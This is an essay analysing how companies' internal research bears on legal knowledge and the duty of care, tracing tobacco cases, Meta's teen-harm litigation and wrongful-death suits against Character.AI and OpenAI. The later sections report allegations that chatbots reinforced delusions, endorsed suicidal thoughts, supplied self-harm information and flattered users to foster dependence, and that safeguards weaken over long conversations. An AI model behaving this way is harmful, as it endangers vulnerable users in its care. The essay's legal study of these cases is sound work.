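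*Haines* gave other courts a procedure for defeating the companies' claim to secrecy, though it did not defeat the claim itself. Lexplug's *American Tobacco Co. v. State* explains that a special master in Florida found enough evidence of crime or fraud to override the claim for eight of thirteen disputed documents, and that the trial judge, following *Haines*, ordered the companies to produce those eight.

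### The Minnesota documents

Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the industry in August 1994, mainly under consumer-protection and antitrust laws. Their lawyers concentrated on documents and obtained about 35 million pages. Liggett settled early, but its files contained material the companies had shared while preparing a common defense. Gehan concluded that Liggett could not give up the other companies' privilege on its own, so the plaintiffs needed the crime-fraud exception to obtain that material.

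In May 1997 the trial judge found that the plaintiffs had made an initial case for the crime-fraud exception to attorney-client privilege. As *Haines* required, the companies then had a chance to respond, and presented some of their evidence at hearings in July without the plaintiffs present. Mark Gehan, the special master, found that the companies had misrepresented the health risks of smoking and had used their lawyers to do it. The dispute over other documents lasted well into the trial, when the US Supreme Court refused to suspend an order to produce tens of thousands of them.

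The case settled on May 8, 1998, just before it was due to go to the jury. The companies agreed to pay the state an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years and Blue Cross $469 million over five. They also accepted limits on their marketing, and the documents became available to the public in two depositories and online. No jury decided whether the companies had broken the law, so the settlement is not a precedent on negligence or fraud.

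The exception requires a crime or fraud, and a company that negligently ignores its own research has usually committed neither. A plaintiff who alleges only negligence must therefore argue that the research was never privileged, because it was ordinary science and not legal advice or preparation for a lawsuit. Minnesota's lawyers made that argument too.

### The federal racketeering case

The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law aimed at organized crime that also allows civil suits. It alleged that the companies had run a joint scheme to deceive smokers, using the mail and broadcasts. The trial, held without a jury, lasted nine months and included almost 14,000 exhibits. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had lied about disease, addiction, nicotine levels, low-tar cigarettes, marketing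 to young people and secondhand smoke, and had suppressed research. The D.C. Circuit largely upheld her judgment in 2009.

The companies said their statements about secondhand smoke were honest opinions, because scientists had not reached a consensus before 1986. The appeal court judged the statements by what the companies themselves knew, and their own research had pointed to the danger since the 1970s. This resembles the superior-knowledge rule, but the court was deciding whether the companies had lied, not whether they had taken reasonable care.

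The government won no damages, but it won court orders that required the companies to stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar" and to publish corrections. In 2015 the D.C. Circuit held that Kessler could not make the companies announce that they had deliberately deceived the public, because RICO orders may only "prevent and restrain" future violations, according to Justia's *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2015).

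### Common knowledge and free choice

After the first official warnings, the companies began arguing in court that everybody knew smoking was dangerous and that smokers had chosen the risk. This is a serious defense to a negligence claim, because a manufacturer generally need not warn people about a danger they already understand, and a plaintiff who knowingly takes a risk may lose some or all of the damages. Mrs. Cipollone's husband repeatedly showed her news reports linking smoking to cancer. She prayed to a saint to protect her from it, and she kept smoking after warnings appeared on the packs.

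But the companies had spent those years telling her that the link was unproven. She testified that she had read their statements and believed tobacco companies "wouldn't do anything that was really going to kill you." Their success in persuading people like her weakens the claim that the danger was common knowledge.

The defense also covers only what people knew. A smoker in 1978 might have known that cigarettes cause cancer but not that she would probably inhale more smoke from a low-tar brand. If she switched brands when she would otherwise have quit, she made that choice without knowing something the manufacturer knew. The defense does not work against people harmed by secondhand smoke, who may never have chosen to smoke.

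Fraud claims let plaintiffs reply more simply that a choice based on misinformation is no real choice, as FindLaw's *What Big Tobacco Did Wrong* points out. In the racketeering case, the companies argued that their denials could not have mattered because the public already knew the truth. The D.C. Circuit disagreed because the test was whether a reasonable buyer would consider the subject important, not whether that buyer would believe the companies.

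### Liability for lying and liability for carelessness

The table lists what the plaintiffs won in the three main cases.

| Case | What succeeded | What failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cipollone* (1988 verdict) | Failure to warn, without damages; breach of express warranty | Fraud, conspiracy and safer-design claims | $400,000 award, overturned in 1990; family dropped the case in 1992 |
| Minnesota (1998) | No verdict | No verdict | Settlement and public document archive |
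| *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006) | Racketeering and conspiracy, based on mail and wire fraud | Allegation that the companies deliberately held back safer designs | Court orders, largely upheld in 2009 |

A company that finds a hidden defect and keeps selling the product without disclosing it may be negligent even if it never makes a false statement. Fraud, in turn, does not require superior knowledge, since a company may commit it by denying a danger that its competitors know about and textbooks describe. The tobacco companies denied both hidden and widely known dangers, so a finding that they lied does not establish that they knew more than others about every danger.

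Fraud is harder to prove than negligence in one respect, because it requires dishonesty. The D.C. Circuit looked for a dishonest state of mind in the particular officers who made or approved each statement, and doubted that a court could infer one by combining what different employees knew. But it cited an earlier decision under which a company's knowledge of facts can be combined in this way. A plaintiff claiming negligence may therefore be able to rely on a laboratory's findings without proving that the chief executive read them.

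The plaintiff must still show what a reasonable company would have done with the knowledge, and the tobacco cases provide little guidance on this. The safer-design allegations failed in both *Cipollone* and the racketeering case, and federal law blocked many claims about warnings. The fraud cases did not require courts to decide whether a careful company would have stopped selling cigarettes altogether.

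In an earlier case, the family of a smoker named Lartigue lost to Reynolds at a trial in 1960, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict because a manufacturer is not an insurer "against the unknowable." Reynolds had Teague's 1953 survey in its files at the time, which would have been strong evidence against any claim that the company could not have foreseen the risk. Ciresi and colleagues believe that such documents would surely have changed the verdict, but that is too confident, since the trial judge thought the jury had not accepted that smoking caused Lartigue's cancer.

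Smokers have also won negligence claims. In a Florida class action, *Engle*, a jury found in 1999 that the companies had been negligent as well as fraudulent, and in 2006 the Florida Supreme Court allowed individual smokers to rely on those findings in their own suits. The jury did not specify what the companies should have done differently, so the negligence finding cannot show how much more care the companies owed because of their private research.

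## Meta's studies of its teenage users

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began hiring social scientists more than a decade ago to study how its services affect people. In 2026, juries in California and New Mexico heard evidence about what Meta's staff had learned, and both found against the company.

The litigation matters to software developers because a software company can study harm in ways that outsiders can't. It has a record of what each user did, can survey users inside the app, and can change a feature for some of them and compare the results. An outside researcher usually depends on volunteers and their memories. *Mountains of Evidence*, written by campaigners against teenage social media use and published by After Babel, introduces a catalogue of 31 internal Meta studies that became public only through whistleblowers or litigation.

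### What Meta's researchers found

In 2020 Meta scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, which measured the effect of deactivating Facebook and Instagram. Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) reports that, according to company documents, people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves with others less. School districts suing Meta obtained the documents in discovery and allege that Meta buried causal evidence of harm. TechSpot reports that internal correspondence cited in the suit attributed the result to negative press about social media, and that Meta's leaders ended the project.

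Meta's doubt about the method was reasonable. People know when they have stopped using Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and therefore report that they do. The result was also about Facebook, so it is only indirect evidence about teenagers on Instagram. But Meta could have run more experiments to investigate its doubt, just as the asbestos companies could have repeated the Saranac work on mice.

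Outsiders could run this kind of experiment too. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found small improvements in well-being. On Lord Mance's approach in *Baker*, Meta could therefore argue that Mercury gave it little fresh knowledge. The argument would be weaker for an experiment that changed only one feature of the app, because outsiders can rarely run one.

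The best-known research appears in slides that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked to the Wall Street Journal in 2021. According to one slide, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Meta replied that some of the research had involved only 40 teenagers. It added that for 11 of the 12 problems on one slide, including loneliness and anxiety, girls who had the problem were more likely to say Instagram helped than to say it made things worse.

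The 32 percent is a share of only the girls who felt bad about their bodies. If 400 girls in 1,000 felt that way, 128 of them would have said Instagram made it worse, or about 13 percent of the whole group. That is still a lot of people on a service with millions of teenage users. But the girls were giving their own opinion of the cause, and such a survey can't show whether they were right.

At the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyers questioned Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about other documents. In one, a 2019 report that Instagram commissioned from outside researchers, teenagers described their use of the app in terms that suggested compulsion. In another, a message from the same year, a senior executive raised concerns about age checks with Zuckerberg and others. Zuckerberg said the lawyers were mischaracterizing the documents, according to the Law Society of Ireland's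 *Social media on trial*. The teenagers' descriptions don't establish how common compulsive use is. The message is better evidence of actual knowledge at the top of the company, because it went to Zuckerberg directly.

### Design features and other people's posts

Federal law limited what the plaintiffs could claim. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that somebody else provides. A parent generally can't sue Instagram, for example, merely because it carried a stranger's post promoting self-harm. The First Amendment also protects a publisher's decisions about what speech to carry and how to arrange it.

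The plaintiffs therefore concentrated on features such as autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll, which keeps adding posts so the user never reaches the end. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court let these claims go to trial. *Landmark $6 Million Verdict Holds Social Media Platforms Liable* (Nunez, Harper and German, 2026) quotes her reasoning that a company can be liable for harm from infinite scroll itself, even if the scrolling also led the user to harmful posts. She rejected the comparison with a publisher's arrangement of material because the features affect how people use the app whatever they view.

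At trial, jurors were told repeatedly not to consider content, according to Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026). Calvert's *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (2026) criticizes the verdict and treats this exclusion of content as central to it. After the trial, Meta argued that the plaintiff's addiction came from other people's messages, likes and photos, the law firm Hollingsworth LLP reports.

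Meta is right that people would not keep scrolling without posts to see. But a feature can make people use an app compulsively whatever posts it shows them, and a company can change the feature without removing any posts. It is harder to prove how much of the harm came from the feature. Mercury's participants gave up their friends' posts and the infinite scroll at the same time, so the experiment could not separate their effects. The body-image survey had the same weakness. Section 230 therefore makes such research less useful for proving causation, though a plaintiff can still use the research to show that the company knew of a danger.

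Other courts have allowed claims against Meta to proceed. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts severely limited section 230 in that state's suit, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026). In August the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not immediately appeal a ruling that denied it section 230 protection. The digital rights group EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) warns that small services will now face long and costly lawsuits before they can rely on the statute.

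### The *K.G.M.* verdict

The plaintiff in the first Los Angeles trial was a 20-year-old woman whom the court identified as K.G.M. She said she became addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child and that this worsened her mental health. She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before trial. On March 25, 2026, the jury found against Meta and Google, which owns YouTube.

The jurors answered yes to seven questions about Meta, which appear in the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026). In shortened form, they were:

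1. Was Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did Meta know, or should it reasonably have known, that Instagram's design or operation was dangerous, or likely to be, when a minor used it in a foreseeable way?
4. Was Meta aware, or ought it to have been, that people using Instagram would fail to see this danger?
5. Did Meta fail to give an adequate warning?
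6. Would a reasonable platform designer or operator in the same or similar circumstances have given a warning or instructions on safe use?
7. Was the lack of an adequate warning or instructions a substantial factor in harming her?

The jurors gave the same answers about YouTube. Only nine of the 12 had to agree, and they voted 10 to 2 on every question, Good Morning America reported.

Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) reported that the jury had found that the companies knew of the danger. That claim goes further than the jury's "yes" to question 3, which covers both actual and constructive knowledge. A juror who thought Meta did not know of the danger but should have investigated would also have answered yes.

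On a second form, the jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70 percent and YouTube for 30 percent. It found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud." It then added punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against Google, according to the legal newspaper Daily Journal. Meta's total was therefore $4.2 million and Google's $1.8 million.

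Both companies asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused on June 9. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her finding of substantial evidence that Instagram's design caused the harm "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared." Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta maintains that nobody can link teenage mental health to a single app. A trial verdict does not bind other courts, and an appeals court could reverse this one on section 230 grounds without deciding what Meta knew.

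### How much the internal research proved

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that K.G.M.'s lawyers said evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury. They may be right, but they have an interest in saying so, and jurors don't give reasons. Another reason for caution is that the jury gave the same answers about YouTube, although Meta's research could not show what Google knew. Google's own documents or the evidence about design must have been enough in its case.

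Question 1 concerned breach, so K.G.M. needed evidence of both what Meta knew and what a reasonable company would have done differently. A default time limit costs little to program, although it may cost a lot in lost advertising revenue. The jurors did not have to say which feature Meta should have changed or what should have replaced it, so other developers can learn little from the verdict about what safe design requires.

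The research was probably more useful for the failure-to-warn claim. A company that has asked its users about compulsive use will struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. If it kept the answers to itself, it will also struggle to argue that parents already understood the danger, the common-knowledge defense that tobacco companies used. The defendants argued instead that no warning would have changed how K.G.M. used the apps. Internal research on harm does not rebut that argument, which is about causation, but the jury rejected it in its answer to question 7.

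Question 6 allows for the superior-knowledge rule because it refers to the operator's circumstances. But nobody asked the jurors whether Meta knew more than other platform companies, so their verdict, though consistent with the rule, is not a decision about it.

The punitive damages are the best evidence that the jury believed Meta had actual knowledge. K.G.M. had to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Under California law, each requires some form of intent or awareness, so constructive knowledge is not enough. A company is liable for punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent took part in the conduct or approved it. A study that never left the research department would therefore be weak support for punitive damages, and the documents that reached Zuckerberg are more useful to a plaintiff.

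In her June ruling, Kuhl found substantial evidence that Meta had shown "a willful and conscious disregard for the rights and safety of its minor users." The quotation comes from *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a statement by the Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that represents K.G.M. as well as families in cases about AI chatbots. Kuhl had to decide only whether a jury could reasonably have reached this conclusion.

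### New Mexico and the other states

The day before the *K.G.M.* verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer-protection law by failing to safeguard minors from sexual predators and by misleading the public about safety, according to the Harvard Gazette (2026). The penalty was $375 million. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and to take measures to protect young users, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The case did not depend on negligence, but internal research could still help to prove that the company's public statements were misleading, as in the tobacco racketeering case.

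Most other states sued Meta together in federal court, alleging that it had misled the public and illegally collected data from children under 13. The trial began on August 18, 2026. Jurors heard from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, and from employees who had studied how teenagers used tools meant to curb excessive use. On August 26 the states announced a settlement, so the jury never decided the case.

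The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) sets out the settlement's terms, which needed court approval. Users under 18 would get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., and only a parent could lift either. An independent auditor would check compliance and could report concerns to the attorneys general. Meta would pay $12.19 billion over ten years. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026), the total would rise to $17.1 billion only if other platforms agreed to similar terms and payments. New Mexico and Florida are not part of the settlement.

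Meta has also settled individual cases. In May it avoided the first federal trial of a school district's claim, Claims Journal (2026) reported, so no jury considered Project Mercury in that case. In October it settled the second Los Angeles test case during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*. Thousands of other suits by individuals and school districts continue.

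| Case | Main claims | Outcome for Meta | Did a court decide what Meta did wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K.G.M.* | Negligence and failure to warn | $4.2 million, under appeal | Yes, by jury verdict |
| New Mexico | Consumer protection | $375 million, then $567 million more | Yes, by jury verdict and a judge's later order |
| Other states | Deception and children's privacy | $12.19 billion to $17.1 billion, plus changes to the apps | No, settled during trial |
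| First federal school-district case | Harm from the apps' design | Settled | No, settled before trial |
| Second Los Angeles case | Harm to a young user's mental health | Settled | No, settled during jury selection |

The settlement with the states is far larger than both verdicts combined, but it is weaker evidence of the standard of care, because companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial and the risk of a bigger award. Meta agreed to the two-hour limit, but no court has held that a reasonable platform must have one.

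### Did Meta cut back its research?

After the verdicts, Vanian (2026) pointed out in *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* that research Meta had commissioned to show it took risks seriously had become a liability. The worry is that other companies will respond by not doing such research. Judge Inglis saw a similar problem in *Baker*, where employers with safety departments were liable sooner than those without.

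There is good evidence that Meta considered doing less research of this kind. In September 2021, soon after the Wall Street Journal's articles about the leaked slides, Zuckerberg asked senior managers whether the company should change its approach to research on social issues. 9to5Mac's *Zuckerberg on why Meta should do less safety research* reports that he remarked that Apple did not seem to study such things. Particle.news' *Unsealed Emails Show Zuckerberg Considered Scaling Back Meta’s Social-Issue Research* recounts that the managers discussed centralizing the sensitive work, outsourcing it or disbanding some of the teams, and favored centralizing it. The following month, Zuckerberg told financial analysts that Meta had "an open culture" that encouraged research, Fortune (2021) reported. Meta says it remains committed to transparent research.

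The evidence that Meta actually did less research is weaker. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said that the research teams had once worked fairly freely but no longer seemed to, according to TechDefused. Improve the News' *Meta Faces Whistleblower Claims Over VR Child Safety Research* summarizes whistleblowers' 2025 claims that Meta had ordered researchers to delete evidence of sexual approaches to children in virtual reality and had stopped collecting data on users under ten. Meta disputes these claims. Centralizing research could also restrict who sees the results without reducing the number of studies.

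The courts are hard to blame, because Meta ended Project Mercury in 2020, before Haugen's leak and years before any jury saw the company's research. Zuckerberg wrote the email after damaging press coverage, not after a verdict. Embarrassment may therefore discourage companies from doing research even when nobody is suing them, although the prospect of a lawsuit could add to the effect.

Stopping the research would not have protected Meta from the negligence claim, because question 3 also covered what the company should have known. The 2021 emails became evidence when a court unsealed them in New Mexico's case. A jury could take a discussion about whether to stop studying harm as a sign that the managers expected to find more of it.

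## Suits over deaths linked to ChatGPT and Character.AI

Families have sued several AI companies over suicides and killings that followed conversations with chatbots. Users type their thoughts into the chatbots, and the companies can keep and search that text, so they can learn things about users that Meta could learn only from surveys. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, counted more than 30 suits over suicides, mass shootings and other harms by the start of September 2026, most of them about OpenAI's ChatGPT.

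Most of what the public has heard about the companies' knowledge comes from complaints, which set out what plaintiffs intend to prove rather than what a court has found. When a defendant asks a judge to dismiss a case at the start, the judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim. By early December 2026, none of the reported rulings in these cases had decided whether an AI company breached the standard of care.

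### The warnings inside Google

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he downloaded Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, in April 2023. He grew attached to a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and his schoolwork and mental health declined. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with the chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. Judge Anne Conway's 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, sets out Garcia's allegations.

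The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a chatbot model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public, and Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. Google began supplying the company with specialized computing in 2023. In August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders.

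Garcia alleged that Google employees had warned that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to a chatbot's text, because people naturally read fluent language as coming from somebody who means it. She said this happened to her son. But the passage she quoted comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues that any AI company could have read. Under Lord Mance's approach in *Baker*, Google gained no fresh knowledge from it.

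She also alleged that internal Google reports revealed defects in LaMDA. If she described those reports accurately, they are better evidence, because outsiders could not test an unreleased model. Google's refusal to release LaMDA suggests it took some danger seriously, though "safety and fairness" could cover many problems besides emotional attachment.

### How the *Garcia* court treated knowledge

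Google's knowledge mattered most to the claim that it had aided and abetted Character Technologies. That claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, and even recklessness is not enough. Conway relied on an appeals court decision about a bank whose fraud investigator had looked into a customer's accounts and whose internal report mentioned them repeatedly. The court had held that these facts could show that the bank knew of the customer's Ponzi scheme. Conway thought the alleged reports on LaMDA similarly supported a plausible inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

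The inference is generous to Garcia. The bank had investigated the same accounts the fraudster used, whereas Google's staff had studied LaMDA, not Character.AI. Their findings would show knowledge of Character.AI's defects only if the two models were very similar. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model behind the app, but partly "on information and belief," a phrase plaintiffs use for things they believe but cannot yet prove. Google told the legal news service Law360 that it had created no part of the app and that the companies were "entirely separate," according to *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

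The defendants' alleged knowledge also helped Garcia establish a duty of care. They argued that they owed her son no duty because Florida law does not usually require anyone to prevent the suicide of a person who is not in their custody. Conway agreed that Garcia had no authority for treating control over an app as custody. But Florida also recognizes a duty when an activity creates a foreseeable risk to others and the defendant can control that risk. Conway found the complaint "replete with allegations" that the defendants were aware of the app's dangers, and held that this was enough. As in *Chandler v Cape*, knowledge was relevant to whether a duty existed, and whether the companies had breached that duty remained to be decided.

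The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that those words were speech. She also let the product-liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Garcia's complaints about the design indicate that she thought the danger required precautions such as checking users' ages, letting users report problems and exclude indecent content, and removing human mannerisms like simulated typing. She also wanted a warning, and said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the risks.

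In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle. They did not disclose the terms, and no jury considered Google's reports.

### *Raine* and the week of testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. Adam used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The Raines allege that OpenAI moved up the launch to beat a Google announcement, compressed months of planned safety testing into one week, and overruled staff who objected.

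These allegations differ from the ones about LaMDA because an employee who asks for more time to test a model has not necessarily found anything wrong with it. Proving the objections would show that OpenAI knew its testing was incomplete, but not that it knew the model would respond badly to a suicidal teenager. The expert standard in *Borel* would help the Raines, because it charges a manufacturer with knowledge of what proper testing would have revealed, but they would still need evidence of what the missing tests would have found. The objections would be more useful in showing that OpenAI skipped the tests deliberately.

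OpenAI answered in November 2025 that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing before release, including testing for mental health. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to OpenAI, Adam told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

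How much the test results help OpenAI depends on what the tests covered. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that its safeguards can become less reliable over long conversations. A model could therefore pass a test of short exchanges and still fail to protect a user who talks to it for months. The post does not show when OpenAI learned of the weakness, and the Raines will presumably look for that date in discovery. If staff measured the problem before April 2025, OpenAI had actual knowledge of it while Adam was using the product.

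The case is still at an early stage. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI in California's state courts and paused them until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The coordination order from the Superior Court of California (2026) lists *Raine* among them. In July, Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reported that the group had grown to about two dozen suits, that lawyers expected 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

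A related case, proceeding separately in federal court, concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause the case in April. He was deciding whether it overlapped too much with the state proceedings, not whether OpenAI had been careless.

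### What the states allege

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, the first state to do so. It alleges that they failed to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous and marketed it as safe and reliable, including for children. On October 14 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that these are separate cases but share lawyers and long identical passages.

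The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. They say warnings from whistleblowers and other internal critics should have made OpenAI aware of the dangers. They allege that the company instead rushed from one model to the next without enough safety testing. They also cite the models' sycophancy, or tendency to flatter and agree with users, as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make people dependent on the product. Iowa adds a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which California has also sued over.

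According to Bernard and Hendrix, OpenAI responds that it has built strong protections for younger users and wants to work with the states on industry-wide rules.

Much of this concerns whether OpenAI's public statements were true, so a state could win, as in the tobacco racketeering case, without any court deciding how much testing a careful developer would have done. The whistleblowers' evidence could still help private plaintiffs with negligence claims, depending on how specific it is. A general complaint that the company moves too fast proves much less than a memo reporting that a particular model encouraged suicidal users in testing.

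### Three kinds of knowledge

The plaintiffs' allegations concern three kinds of knowledge, each of which calls for different precautions: how a model tends to behave, how many users are in crisis, and what a particular user is planning.

| What the company allegedly knew | Main example | Precautions plaintiffs want |
|---|---|---|
| A model's general tendency | GPT-4o's responses to vulnerable users | Longer testing, safer design and warnings |
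| How often users show signs of crisis | OpenAI's figures of October 2025 | Automatic limits on conversations about self-harm, and alerts to emergency contacts |
| The danger from one identified user | The Tumbler Ridge shooter's account | A report to the police and an effective ban |

### A model's general tendency

According to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases say that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, endorses suicidal thoughts and gives people information on how to harm themselves. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" exposing the public to such risks. One of its October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with the chatbot.

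A developer can respond to this kind of knowledge without identifying anyone. It can delay the release, retrain the model or block certain replies. The Raines allege that OpenAI already had suitable technology, since it blocks requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, the engineering would have cost little, but the burden in Hand's formula also includes inconvenience and other harms. Some people talk to a chatbot about suicide because they have nobody else to tell, and an abrupt refusal might leave them worse off. OpenAI would therefore have a good argument against blocking every mention of suicide, but a much weaker one against blocking information about methods.

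Developers could also argue that everyone in the field knows chatbots are sycophantic. This would help a company whose own tests had found nothing unusual, but not one whose tests showed its model was more sycophantic than the published research suggested, because only that company would know how dangerous its product was.

### How often users show signs of crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates that in a given week about 0.15 percent of active ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

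The figures do not show that ChatGPT harmed any of these users. A crisis hotline would record a far higher percentage without having made its callers suicidal. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimates are uncertain.

OpenAI counts more than a million suicidal users a week, which makes it very difficult to argue that such users are unforeseeable. In *Raine*, OpenAI says that Adam misused ChatGPT in breach of its terms of use. But a manufacturer must usually guard against misuse it can foresee, and OpenAI can foresee this kind from its own figures.

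The number of users also affects how much a precaution is worth. Suppose tests show that a model gives a harmful reply to 1 in 100 people who discuss suicide with it. That means 10 harmful replies a week at a service with 1,000 such users a week, and 12,000 at one with 1.2 million. A software change that prevents half of them would protect 5 people a week at the small service and 6,000 at the large one, but might cost both companies about the same to write. A developer therefore needs to know both the failure rate and the number of people exposed to judge whether a precaution is worthwhile.

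No company could have its staff read and answer 1.2 million conversations a week, so the precautions plaintiffs propose are mostly automatic. The parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide after ChatGPT sent him affectionate farewells, want a court to order OpenAI to end conversations about self-harm automatically and to notify users' emergency contacts. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) discusses the Shamblin and Raine cases and explains that plaintiffs are applying established doctrines, such as negligence and strict products liability, to a new kind of harm. Notifying a contact is more intrusive than showing a hotline number, because it reveals something private and may be a mistake, so the estimates alone do not establish that a reasonable company would do it.

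Any chatbot developer could have read OpenAI's figures since October 2025, and a court could treat them as something a competent developer ought to know. But Adam Raine died six months earlier, so his parents would need internal statistics from before his death to show that OpenAI had actual knowledge of how common such conversations were.

### One identified user and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June. Its automated systems had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning," according to a suit filed on behalf of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter gravely wounded. OpenAI says it considered alerting the police but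 did not (Associated Press, 2026).

Gebala's mother first sued in British Columbia in March, alleging that OpenAI "had specific knowledge of the shooter's long-range planning" (CBC News, *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim suing OpenAI*). Seven suits followed in California in April, and 30 more in September from students, teachers and others who had been at the school. The provincial government then sued too, asserting that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*).

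The plaintiffs say that people at OpenAI, not just its software, assessed the threat. Tumbler RidgeLines' *Cia, Maya and Dalia file lawsuit against OpenAI, makers of ChatGPT* reports an allegation that the system sent the flagged posts to about a dozen human moderators. The California plaintiffs allege that an investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that some members of the safety team urged the company to alert the authorities.

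In *Raine*, Adam's parents allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and their lawyers, Edelson PC, say in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that no meaningful intervention followed. If no employee saw those flags, OpenAI can argue that it had only an unread record. A court might answer that a company that builds a system to detect danger should check the results, but that would establish only constructive knowledge. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, by contrast, the investigators' knowledge should count as OpenAI's, like the factory doctor's in *Stokes*, because OpenAI employed them to assess such threats.

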